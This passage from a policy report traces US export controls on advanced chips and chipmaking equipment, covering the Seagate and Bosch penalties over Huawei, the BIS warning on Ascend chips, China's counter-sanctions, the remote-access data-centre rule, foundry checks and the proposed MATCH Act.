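| Laser inspection system | Company One | Detected tiny pits, bumps and particles on the disks |
| Ion beam etching | Company Two | Shaped the sensor, the writer and the surface on which the slider floats |
| Ion beam deposition | Company Two | Laid down very even films for the sensor |
| Physical vapour deposition | Company Two | Laid down thin films of metal and insulating material |

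All of these machines were direct products of specified US technology, and Seagate used each of them at some stage of production. Under the August 2020 definition, that made the drives subject to the EAR when Huawei was a party to the sale.

Seagate had looked only at the last stage of manufacturing. In October 2022 it was still arguing that the drives were not subject to the regulations, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. A person familiar with the case said in Free Malaysia Today's *US says Seagate may have flouted laws with Huawei deals* (2022) that the drives came from China and Thailand and had too little US content for the *de minimis* test, but that BIS was counting equipment used to make any component, however far back in the process. Under Seagate's interpretation, a manufacturer could easily have avoided the rule by using American machines to make the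 difficult parts and assembling the product in a building that had none.

Seagate's only two competitors, Western Digital and Toshiba, stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate's finance chief said in September 2020 that he saw no particular restriction, and Seagate became Huawei's sole supplier. That December, Seagate and Huawei signed a three-year agreement. Company Two warned Seagate in writing in January 2021 that its etching and deposition machines could trigger the licence requirement, but Seagate kept shipping for another eight months. In total, Seagate sent Huawei about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion, and BIS counted 429 violations.

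The order confirms the penalty of $300 million, which Seagate is paying in twenty quarterly instalments of $15 million from October 2023 to July 2028. *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) describes it as BIS's largest standalone administrative penalty up to then, and more than twice the estimated net profit on the sales. The penalty is 27% of the value of the drives, but ECRA allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, which here would have been about $2.2 billion. Seagate also had to accept audits over several years and a five-year denial order, which BIS suspended. If BIS activated the order, Seagate would face the type of sanction that Dresser France faced in 1982.

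Seagate settled and admitted the conduct, so no judge ruled on whether BIS had interpreted the rule correctly. The case is also weak evidence about enforcement against foreign companies, because Seagate runs its business from Fremont, California, and BIS could have reached its managers and bank accounts under almost any theory of jurisdiction.

Bosch, the German engineering group, is better evidence on that point. In June 2026 it agreed to pay BIS $36 million for sending Huawei sensors and software without the required licences between September 2020 and September 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). The sales were worth $72 million, twice the penalty, according to Morales (2026) in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*. Bosch cooperated and became the first company to avoid prosecution under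 a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. US law can cover a sensor or a piece of software on several grounds, so the direct product rule may not have been the basis for this case. Still, a large European manufacturer chose to settle with BIS. Refusing may become more expensive, as penalties are already rising and pending bills could raise them further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*.

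### The warning about Ascend chips

By 2025 Huawei was selling its Ascend AI processors as an alternative to Nvidia's. BIS could not stop Huawei from designing them, but on 13 May it warned others about using them. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and also covers any other chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds and comes from a company headquartered in China.

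General Prohibition 10 is the part of the EAR that deals with tainted goods. If somebody has broken the regulations in connection with an item, nobody who knows about it may buy, sell, store, finance, service or use that item. To apply this to a Chinese chip, BIS reasoned as follows:

- The designer probably used American software, or the factory probably used equipment derived from American technology, so the chip is probably subject to the EAR.
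- Somebody would then have needed a US licence to send the design files to the factory, and again to send the finished chips back to the designer or seller.
- An organisation listed under footnote 1 or footnote 4 may also have taken part, which would have required a licence too.
- Unless BIS granted those licences, the chip's production probably involved a violation, and anyone who uses the chip knowing this risks committing another.

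The argument covers a chip that a Chinese company designed, a Chinese factory made and a Chinese data centre bought, even if none of them dealt with an American supplier at the time. BIS told potential users to ask their supplier whether the necessary licences existed. It threatened those who went ahead without them with fines, imprisonment or loss of export privileges, but exempted anyone who obtained a chip only to analyse it, for example by taking it apart.

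Each step rests on a probability, which can be enough because the EAR define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability. BIS used the words "high probability" twice in three pages of guidance, so a company that had read it would find it hard to argue later that it lacked knowledge.

The department's press release originally said, more bluntly, that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The department changed the wording within days. The current version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), announces guidance "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. The Japan Times reported both wordings.

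The first wording declared every use illegal, while the second describes a risk. The second is closer to the guidance itself, in which BIS had written that the chips were "likely" made in breach. The legal position hardly changed, since BIS kept the guidance in place, as Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) noted. The edit probably had more to do with diplomacy than with law. According to Fortune (2025), the United States had just cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30% after talks in Geneva, and Beijing was accusing Washington of undermining the agreement reached there.

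### Beijing's counter-threats

The softer wording did not satisfy China. On 21 May its commerce ministry warned that any organisation or individual that implemented or helped implement the American measures could be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and would bear legal responsibility. Wang (2025) reported the statement in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* for the state-owned China Daily, and Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* translates it. The 2021 law gives Beijing broad discretion to penalise companies that follow foreign restrictions on China, and it allows people who suffer losses as a result to sue.

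This exposed some companies to risks from both the US and China. A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur that runs Nvidia chips and has customers in Shanghai could lose its American supplies if it bought Ascend processors. If it cancelled an order for them and cited the BIS guidance, it could be sued in China. Its safest course would be to buy Nvidia chips and give their speed as the reason. It would then have avoided Ascend processors, as the US government wanted, and the Chinese government would struggle to prove that it had done so to comply with US law.

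In October 2025 the ministry went further and copied the American approach. Its Announcement No. 61 applied Chinese export law to goods that other countries made with Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic components. Like the EAR, it had a content test and a direct product test. Under the content test, listed foreign goods would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, compared with the usual American limit of 25%. Under the direct product test, goods would need a licence if their makers had used Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets. The ministry planned to review applications case by case if they involved the most advanced chips, the machines that make them, or AI with potential military uses.

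The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October. BIS also suspended its new Affiliates Rule, which had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. The Chinese suspension has now passed its original end date, so a manufacturer that relied on it would need to confirm that the ministry had extended it.

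China refines most of the world's rare earths, and manufacturers elsewhere cannot quickly replace that supply, just as TSMC cannot quickly replace its American tools. If Washington used the direct product rule to dictate the design of foreign chips, Beijing could claim the same right over products that contain its magnets. Either president can also trade away such a rule in a tariff negotiation, which makes it a poor basis for a chip mandate that depends on hardware that takes years to develop.

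China has since acted on its threats. Its 2021 blocking rules let the commerce ministry forbid compliance with a foreign law, much as a British minister could in 1982, but the ministry issued no such order until May 2026. *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), a client note from the law firm Debevoise, describes the change.

On 2 May the ministry banned compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries linked to trade with Iran. According to Xing (2026) in *Sanctions 2026*, the order is Announcement No. 21 and is based on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and three other measures. It binds Chinese people and companies, the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and foreigners in China. They can apply for an exemption, but risk warnings and fines if they disobey. Chinese parties can also sue any company, Chinese or foreign,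 whose compliance with the sanctions harms them.

On 15 May the justice ministry used a newer and broader instrument, State Council Order 835, against an EU subsidy investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. The government had issued the order only a month earlier. China's Ministry of Commerce announced that no organisation or individual may carry out, or help carry out, the EU's measures. The ban is not limited to people in China, and Debevoise thinks Order 835 arguably applies abroad, though it is unclear what a company outside China would have to do.

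Neither order concerns chips. But the Nuctech investigation angered Beijing partly because EU officials had demanded information from inside China, and location checks and usage reports would also send data out of the country. BIS's advice to question Chinese suppliers about their licences could also conflict with a companion regulation, Order 834, which prohibits certain supply-chain investigations.

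Unlike France in 1982, Beijing could not requisition the goods in dispute, because TSMC's factory in Nanjing makes older types of chip, not advanced accelerators. It can still punish the TSMC subsidiary, or any other company with sales, staff or suppliers in China, for following an American mandate.

### What a rival's factory would build

The 2020 controls deprived Huawei of TSMC's best production lines but did not keep it out of advanced chips permanently. In 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, a Chinese foundry that was itself on the Entity List. US officials issued the Ascend guidance because Huawei went on to sell AI processors in numbers that worried them.

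BIS could not have used the same rule to make Huawei put a location check in those processors. The direct product rule lets BIS refuse a licence, which influences a company only if it expects to get one. The Munich company from the earlier example needs TSMC to make its chip and may need a licence to sell it in Malaysia, so it would probably accept a condition about the design. Huawei already expects refusal, so it would gain nothing by adding a check required by the US, and its customers would have good reason to object. BIS could offer Huawei licences in return, but that would let suppliers sell to the company BIS set out to cut off.

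A mandate would therefore bind Nvidia, AMD and the foreign designers that depend on TSMC, while Huawei could advertise chips that no American official can locate or switch off. How much this matters depends on how many Ascend processors Huawei can make and how well they perform. If a data centre in Kuala Lumpur chose Ascend chips, BIS's main legal tool would be General Prohibition 10, and BIS would have to be willing to punish a foreign buyer for using a Chinese chip.

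## The AI chip rule, from October 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022 BIS added a version of the direct product rule for advanced AI chips, in paragraph (h) of section 734.9. It applies to a type of product, unlike the Huawei rule, which BIS aimed at a customer. It first covered only chips bound for China. It now covers chips bound for any country, although BIS has withdrawn the worldwide licence requirement that came with the wider scope, and buyers in most countries need no licence.

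### From China to the whole world

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed controls on advanced chips and computers that contain them. The new paragraph (h) made a foreign-made chip subject to the EAR if the seller knew that it was going to China, or into a computer or other listed equipment bound for China. BIS added Macau in January 2023. The direct product rule still would not have applied if the Munich company had sold its accelerator to Norway or Malaysia.

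Paragraph (h) also covered technology that a company headquartered in China had developed for producing a mask, wafer or die. A chip layout that a design company in Shanghai sends to a foundry in Taiwan is such technology, so BIS could claim jurisdiction over the files before the foundry had made anything. BIS used similar reasoning about design files in its 2025 warning on Huawei's Ascend processors.

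The 2022 controls applied only to chips that combined high performance with connections to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within months Nvidia was selling China the A800, an A100 with slower connections, and it later added a similar version of the H100. In October 2023 BIS responded by dropping connection speed from the definition and adopting the measures it uses now, total processing performance and performance density. The 2022 threshold had led Nvidia to make a leading AI chip worse to avoid needing a licence, although BIS hadn't asked for any particular design. Under a feature mandate, a designer would instead have to add something to get a licence, which is worth doing only if the sales that depend on the licence exceed the engineering cost.

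BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made this change and also widened the list of destinations. Paragraph (h) now covered Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. The additions included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS also began requiring a licence for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they received the chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) dates that requirement to November 2023.

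### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It changed the destination scope of paragraph (h) to "any location worldwide" and required a licence to send the most powerful chips to any country. The rule took effect on 13 January, with most compliance due from 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells (2025).

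BIS created exceptions for many sales so that it would not have to review every one. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, contains their conditions. One exception covered companies both located and headquartered in a group of eighteen close partners, including Norway. Before the first shipment, the buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission. It also had to promise not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's chips reached a cumulative TPP of 253 million, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s.

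Another exception let a single buyer elsewhere receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s. A third was for private companies that developed, manufactured or stored chips on their way to a final customer. They had to keep a count of the chips entering and leaving each site, updated at least every six months.

The rule also controlled the weights of certain advanced AI models (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), unless the developer had published them. A companion direct product rule, in paragraph (l), treated a foreign data centre as a plant and a model trained there as its product. If the data centre's chips were subject to the EAR, the controlled weights were too. A chip made in Taiwan with an American etching tool could therefore be subject to US law, and so could a model trained on that chip in Munich.

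This was a nearly complete legal structure for a worldwide feature mandate. The US asserted jurisdiction over the chips everywhere, buyers everywhere needed either a licence or an exception, and the exceptions already had conditions about what buyers did after the sale. BIS could have added a working location check to those conditions. The European Community had objected to this method in 1982, arguing that private promises to obey American rules could not extend American jurisdiction.

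BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before compliance with most of it became mandatory, the Trump administration announced that it would not be enforced. Morrison Foerster describes protests at the time from the industry and from US partners and allies. A condition requiring new hardware would have added to the burden they already objected to.

For the next eighteen months, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce, and exporters had to work out which parts they still had to follow. A decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, added to the confusion (Holland & Knight, 2026), although the office cannot make BIS enforce anything. BIS (2026) settled one disputed point in guidance of 31 May 2026, which said that companies headquartered in China still needed licences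 because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule.

By then, some data centres had received chips without the required licences. According to Hogan Lovells, the guidance let them keep using, storing and servicing the chips until further notice. With licence-enforcing chips, BIS could instead have ended the chips' run-time authorisations. But it would still have had to decide whether to shut down working data centres in friendly countries over a requirement that many exporters had misunderstood.

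### US law covers more chips than need a licence

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the worldwide licence requirement but did not return the direct product rule to its 2023 scope. In BIS's regulations as they stood in April 2026, paragraph (h) covered a chip that the seller knew was "destined to any location worldwide", and Morrison Foerster list this scope among the things the November rule retained. Sellers always know that the chips they ship are going to some location, so the destination test no longer excludes any chips.

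The change is easiest to see from the sale of one foreign-made accelerator to a local company for its own use:

| Rule | Buyer in Norway | Buyer in Malaysia | Buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Subject to the EAR; licence needed |
| October 2023 | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Subject to the EAR; licence needed |
| January 2025, never enforced | Subject to the EAR; licence or exception needed | Subject to the EAR; licence or exception needed | Subject to the EAR; licence needed |
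| November 2026 | Subject to the EAR; no licence needed | Subject to the EAR; licence needed | Subject to the EAR; licence needed |

BIS probably kept the worldwide scope because its other controls depend on it. For example, BIS wants to require a licence for chips going to a data centre in Norway that will serve Chinese companies. Under the 2023 wording, a chip made in Taiwan and bound for Norway might not have been subject to the EAR, in which case BIS could not have required a licence.

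"Any location worldwide" includes the United States, and paragraph (h) has no exception for it. This makes almost no difference in practice, because BIS requires licences for exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and shipping a chip from Taiwan to a data centre in Texas is none of these.

BIS could not use an export licence to require location checks in chips sold to American data centres, which are among the largest buyers. Nvidia might put the checks in every chip because a single design is cheaper, but it could also sell a version without them at home and one with them abroad, and smugglers would then prefer the American version.

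To make a mandate cover Norway, BIS would have to restore the kind of licence requirement it has just rescinded. Allied governments and chip companies have already opposed such a requirement once.

### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

The November rule restored the older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS added the five because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there might end up in China. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. This could make it easier to build up a mandate gradually, since BIS can add one country at a time without reviving a worldwide requirement.

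Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded from the licence requirement for the five countries, as long as the shipper files reports. An American cloud company can therefore put these chips in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one to do the same.

If BIS put a location check into the licence conditions, only the Malaysian company would have to accept it. Malaysian officials could reasonably object that their companies were under surveillance in their own country while American competitors were not. BIS could avoid this by making the check a condition of the exclusion too. That would be a small legal step because the exclusion already depends on reporting, but the American companies that the exclusion favours would then bear the mandate's costs.

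Since July 2025, Malaysia's government has required a permit to export, tranship or transit advanced AI chips of American origin, but the November list still included Malaysia.

In July 2026, by contrast, BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates out of country groups D:3 and D:4 and into the favoured group A:5. On the country test alone, a chip going to Abu Dhabi therefore no longer needs a licence, while one going to Singapore does. Country groups reflect diplomatic relations as well as the risk of smuggling, so a mandate that followed them would have gaps in countries that had become friendly with the United States.

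BIS also threatened governments. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List. In 1982 the United States punished companies and tried to persuade their governments, whereas the November rule also threatens governments with trade penalties. BIS could make the same threat if a country banned location checks or told its companies to remove them.

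BIS's press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS put it into force without first asking for comments, but companies and foreign governments have until 19 January 2027 to submit them.

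### Data centres that serve Chinese customers

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could lawfully buy Nvidia chips and sell time on them to a customer in Shanghai.

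BIS's new section, 744.24, applies to the chips; BIS has not tried to license the rental itself. A shipper needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will give companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to a "significant" amount of computing power. Access through an intermediary counts. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located" and mainly targets those outside embargoed countries, although Johnson describes it as covering data centres in those countries.

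A few racks of newer hardware can exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips that together perform 180 dense petaflops at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2.88 million, so it takes five racks to exceed the threshold.

This is little computing power by the standards of leading AI developers. The 760 H100s would need a little over a year to reach the EU's systemic-risk level of 10²⁵ operations if each sustained 400 teraflops. A Chinese developer could still train smaller models below the threshold, or try to rent from several unrelated data centres. BIS anticipated part of this by adding up the capacity of "linked data centres", which operators have networked to share resources and workloads as one. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how capacity is added up to be important subjects for industry comments, and suggests operators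 consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese video company can therefore rent more than 760 H100s in Singapore to rank videos, but the data centre would need a licence if the company used the same chips to train a chatbot.

A location check wouldn't help to enforce any of this. The chips in Singapore are where the shipper said they would be, so they would pass a check by a nearby landmark. To find a violation, BIS needs to know who is using them and, because of the exemption, for what. Usage reporting could show how much work the chips had done and perhaps what kind, but not whether the customer's parent company is in Shanghai. That information is in contracts and ownership records, which the rule requires data centres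 to check.

### When the use changes after the sale

If a data centre takes on its first Chinese customers after buying its chips, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. Whoever makes the change, such as the data centre's owner or operator, then needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the person who has the chips took part in the original sale.

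Suppose a Norwegian company buys 2,000 H100s from a reseller for weather forecasting. Two years later it leases half of them to the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese company to train a language model. The leased chips have a combined TPP of almost 16 million, so the Norwegian company needs permission from the US government, although the chips have not moved and it has never dealt with an American supplier.

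So US export law can impose obligations on a chip's owner long after delivery. BIS could use this power to enforce a mandate, by permitting the new use only if the owner installed a location check or sent usage reports. But it can impose such conditions only when a change requires a licence. If the Norwegian company keeps forecasting the weather, it makes no transfer, so there is no licence that BIS could make conditional on a firmware update. This seriously limits any plan to add location checks to chips already in data centres.

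Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". As in 1982, the threat is the loss of future American supplies. Most data centres need replacement parts and will want newer chips within a few years, but the threat is weaker for an owner that plans to run its current chips until they wear out.

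The legal basis for regulating these older arrangements is also open to dispute. BIS commented in the rule on the status of past data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster call those statements significant but "contestable". The operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in which BIS told the industry that its rules did not cover cloud computing. Wiley think the new rule substantially narrows that position but does not entirely reverse it.

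Even where the law is clear, BIS would have trouble discovering the Norwegian company's lease. Customs officers don't see a change of use, and the landlord and tenant may hold the only records of it. BIS can send officials abroad to make checks, but under its own regulations they must respect the host country's laws as far as possible. Chips that reported on their use would give BIS information that didn't depend on the owner's honesty, provided the owner couldn't tamper with the reports.

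### The foundry as a checkpoint

In January 2025, after a TSMC-made chip was found in Huawei's Ascend 910B, BIS issued a due diligence rule for foundries and the companies that package and test chips. BIS described the rule as a response to public requests for more guidance, but it also shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packagers, which now had to overcome a presumption that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a.

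A foundry can check a chip against the limit of 30 billion transistors without knowing what the chip is for or relying on what the designer says about it. It can estimate the number of transistors from the chip's area and the density of the production process. The H100 has 80 billion transistors in 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, a chip would reach 30 billion at a little over 300 square millimetres.

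The presumption puts the check at the factory, which chip designers find hard to avoid. Hundreds of companies design advanced chips, and a new one needs little more than engineers, software and a registered address. Only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced designs, and all of them use American tools. A Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Singapore in a few days, but it still has to take its design to one of those manufacturers.

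The November 2026 changes to the presumption affect designers differently depending on where they or their ultimate parents are. Designers in places where AI chips need a licence lost options, so a company in Singapore is now worse off than the one in Munich, even if both designed the same chip. BIS wants oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries, including those whose real owners may be elsewhere.

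The change worries some manufacturers outside the five countries. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported for the South Korean newspaper ETNews that BIS had sharply narrowed the "fast track" through approved packaging companies. Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers had used this track to quickly handle orders from designers in third countries, and could now lose business. The American industry commented on the original rule only after BIS had published it, when the Semiconductor Industry Association submitted its comments, SIA (2025), two months later.

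A feature mandate could add to the foundry's list of checks, and foreign designers would find it hard to evade. But a security feature is much harder to check than a transistor count. Location verification depends partly on firmware, which the designer can load or change after the chip has left the factory. An authorisation circuit is part of the layout, but each of the small blocks that Petrie proposed would have fewer than 40,000 transistors among tens of billions. The foundry could confirm that something was in the right place, but not easily that it would stop the chip when an authorisation expired.

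The packaging and testing companies are better placed to do that, because they can switch on the finished chip. BIS could require them to give the chip an expired authorisation and check whether it stops working. They already need BIS's approval to vouch for transistor counts, so BIS could make this test a condition of keeping that approval. Many of them have plants in Malaysia, whose government would then have a factory on its own territory to regulate, as France did in 1982.

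## Chipmaking equipment, allied exemptions and the MATCH Act

Advanced chip factories need Dutch and Japanese machines as well as American ones. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. It also leads the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes machines that coat, etch and clean wafers. The United States has repeatedly claimed authority over these companies' sales to China, but has usually exempted countries that have their own export controls on the same machines.

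### Two rules and a list of exempt countries

On 2 December 2024 BIS issued two new versions of the direct product rule, both for chipmaking equipment. According to the law firm Covington, one of them, paragraph (k) of section 734.9, covers a short list of sensitive machines bound for Macau or a D:5 country, which in practice mainly means China. The other, the footnote 5 rule, covers a longer list of machines, but only if an organisation with that footnote on the Entity List is involved. The footnote initially applied to sixteen organisations, including affiliates of the Chinese foundry SMIC.

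BIS also added a third way for a product to meet the test of US inputs. A machine now qualifies if it contains something, such as a chip, that came from a plant with American-derived equipment. If a German company builds a listed machine with no American parts or tools, but its control board has a two-dollar chip that a Taiwanese foundry made with an American etcher, the machine is subject to the EAR when it is going to Shanghai. BIS told exporters to treat even one chip inside the relevant kinds of machine as a warning sign that the footnote 5 rule applies.

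BIS then exempted most of the countries whose companies make such machines. Under paragraph (k), shippers need no licence if they are in a listed country or one with equivalent controls and licensing policies, unless their parent company is Chinese. The list has more than thirty countries: Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and most of the rest of the EU, Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on it.

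The footnote 5 exemptions depend on the place of shipment and the location of the company's headquarters:

| Shipper | Paragraph (k) machine to a Chinese factory | Most other listed machines to a footnote 5 factory |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch company, from the Netherlands | No licence | No licence |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | Licence, unless Seoul has equivalent controls | No licence |
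| Dutch company, from Singapore | Licence, unless Singapore has equivalent controls | No licence |
| Singaporean company, from Singapore | Licence, unless Singapore has equivalent controls | Licence |

A South Korean shipper also needs a US licence to send one further class of machines to a footnote 5 factory if South Korea does not control their export.

A Dutch machine that meets the rule's tests is still subject to the EAR when exported to China, even though it is exempt from the licence requirement. BIS could therefore require a licence for it just by removing the Netherlands from the list of exempt countries.

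### How exemptions brought allies into line

BIS had already used a conditional claim of this kind against ASML. The Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States in January 2023 and introduced their own equipment controls that year. The Dutch controls left out some DUV machines that the United States wanted to keep from advanced Chinese factories. In October 2023 BIS therefore removed the *de minimis* allowance for those machines, unless the exporting country included the machine on its own control list.

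In September 2024 the Dutch government added the machines to its list. ASML announced that it would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for these licences. The change gave the United States the control it wanted while returning decisions on ASML's exports to the Dutch government.

The Netherlands had its own security concerns about these machines, so US pressure was probably not the only reason this worked. Still, the outcome was very different from the open defiance of 1982. The exemption gave the Dutch something to gain by co-operating, which the pipeline controls had not.

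South Korea and Taiwan have also mostly accommodated US policy. In August 2025 BIS announced it would withdraw the standing permissions that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their factories in China. After talks with Seoul, BIS gave both companies annual licences for 2026. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese exporters now need their own government's permission to supply either company.

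### The MATCH Act

BIS has made no substantive change to its equipment controls since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* In April 2026, members of both houses of Congress tried to force a change with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill gives allies 150 days to match US restrictions on chipmaking tools. If they don't, BIS must extend US jurisdiction to all allied tools built with American technology, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action.

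Supporters of the MATCH Act complain that American toolmakers face restrictions that their foreign competitors do not. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026) calls this a gap that the bill would close.

The version that Representative Michael Baumgartner offered to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 20 April, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), has a longer timetable:

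- Within 90 days, US agencies identify the "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make for itself in volume and at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories that matter most.
- Within 120 days, they report to Congress on their talks with allies.
- Within 240 days, they either certify that every allied supplier country has matching controls or list those that do not.
- For countries on that list, the Commerce Department must impose US controls.

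The commerce secretary may extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, with the agreement of the secretaries of state, defence and energy. They must certify that the delay serves national security and that an allied government is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. The commerce secretary may not use the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors. If the president signed this version on 20 December 2026, allies would have until 17 August 2027, or 16 October with the extension.

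The fallback relies on the direct product rule, though the bill's text does not name it. The definition of an "applicable item" covers foreign goods that meet the direct product test or the plant test, or that contain any amount of controlled American content. It also covers goods containing chips, which the bill presumes were designed or made with technology subject to US law.

Baumgartner's text would also let the department restrict the use of American components in foreign machines, or declare that servicing a machine in China breaches General Prohibition 10, the tainted-goods provision that BIS invoked against Huawei's Ascend chips. The text mentions DUV light sources as a possible chokepoint. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego, so Washington could restrict them when they left California, without claiming jurisdiction over the finished machine in the Netherlands.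 BIS would also have to write to the chief executives of the affected foreign companies, setting out their obligations and the penalties.

The US could lift its controls on a country that aligned its own with them, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its controls, for example by granting licences too freely. In 2024 BIS exempted countries by name and left them to run their own systems, but under this text US agencies would judge each ally's licensing decisions every year. The Act would expire after five years.

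### The defence bill

The House committee advanced a version of the bill with significant bipartisan support, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). In July, Senate leaders planned to include it in the annual defence bill along with two AI chip measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The White House was still opposed in August, when conservative groups wrote to House leaders in support of the bills, Semafor reported.

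According to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026), the MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until the Megaspeed scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed.

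As of 4 December, Congress had neither published the final defence bill nor voted on it. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) reports that a vote was due in mid-December and that the measure had almost no chance of failing while it stayed attached to the defence budget. Faisal gives the deadline for allies as 150 days, not the 240 in Baumgartner's text, so allies could not yet be sure how long they would have.

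Negotiators had also narrowed the bill. In Faisal's account, an earlier draft banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the new version would let them do so with US permission. Baumgartner's April text already required a licence for servicing, so the practical effect depends on how readily officials would grant licences. Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly to enforce the law, because President Trump wants good relations with Xi Jinping. The Dutch would then depend on lenient enforcement lasting, since a later administration could apply the same law strictly.

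### The Dutch and European response

China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, and ASML expects the share to be about 20% in 2026. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, roughly a year's sales to China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China also accounted for about 40% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the year to March 2025.

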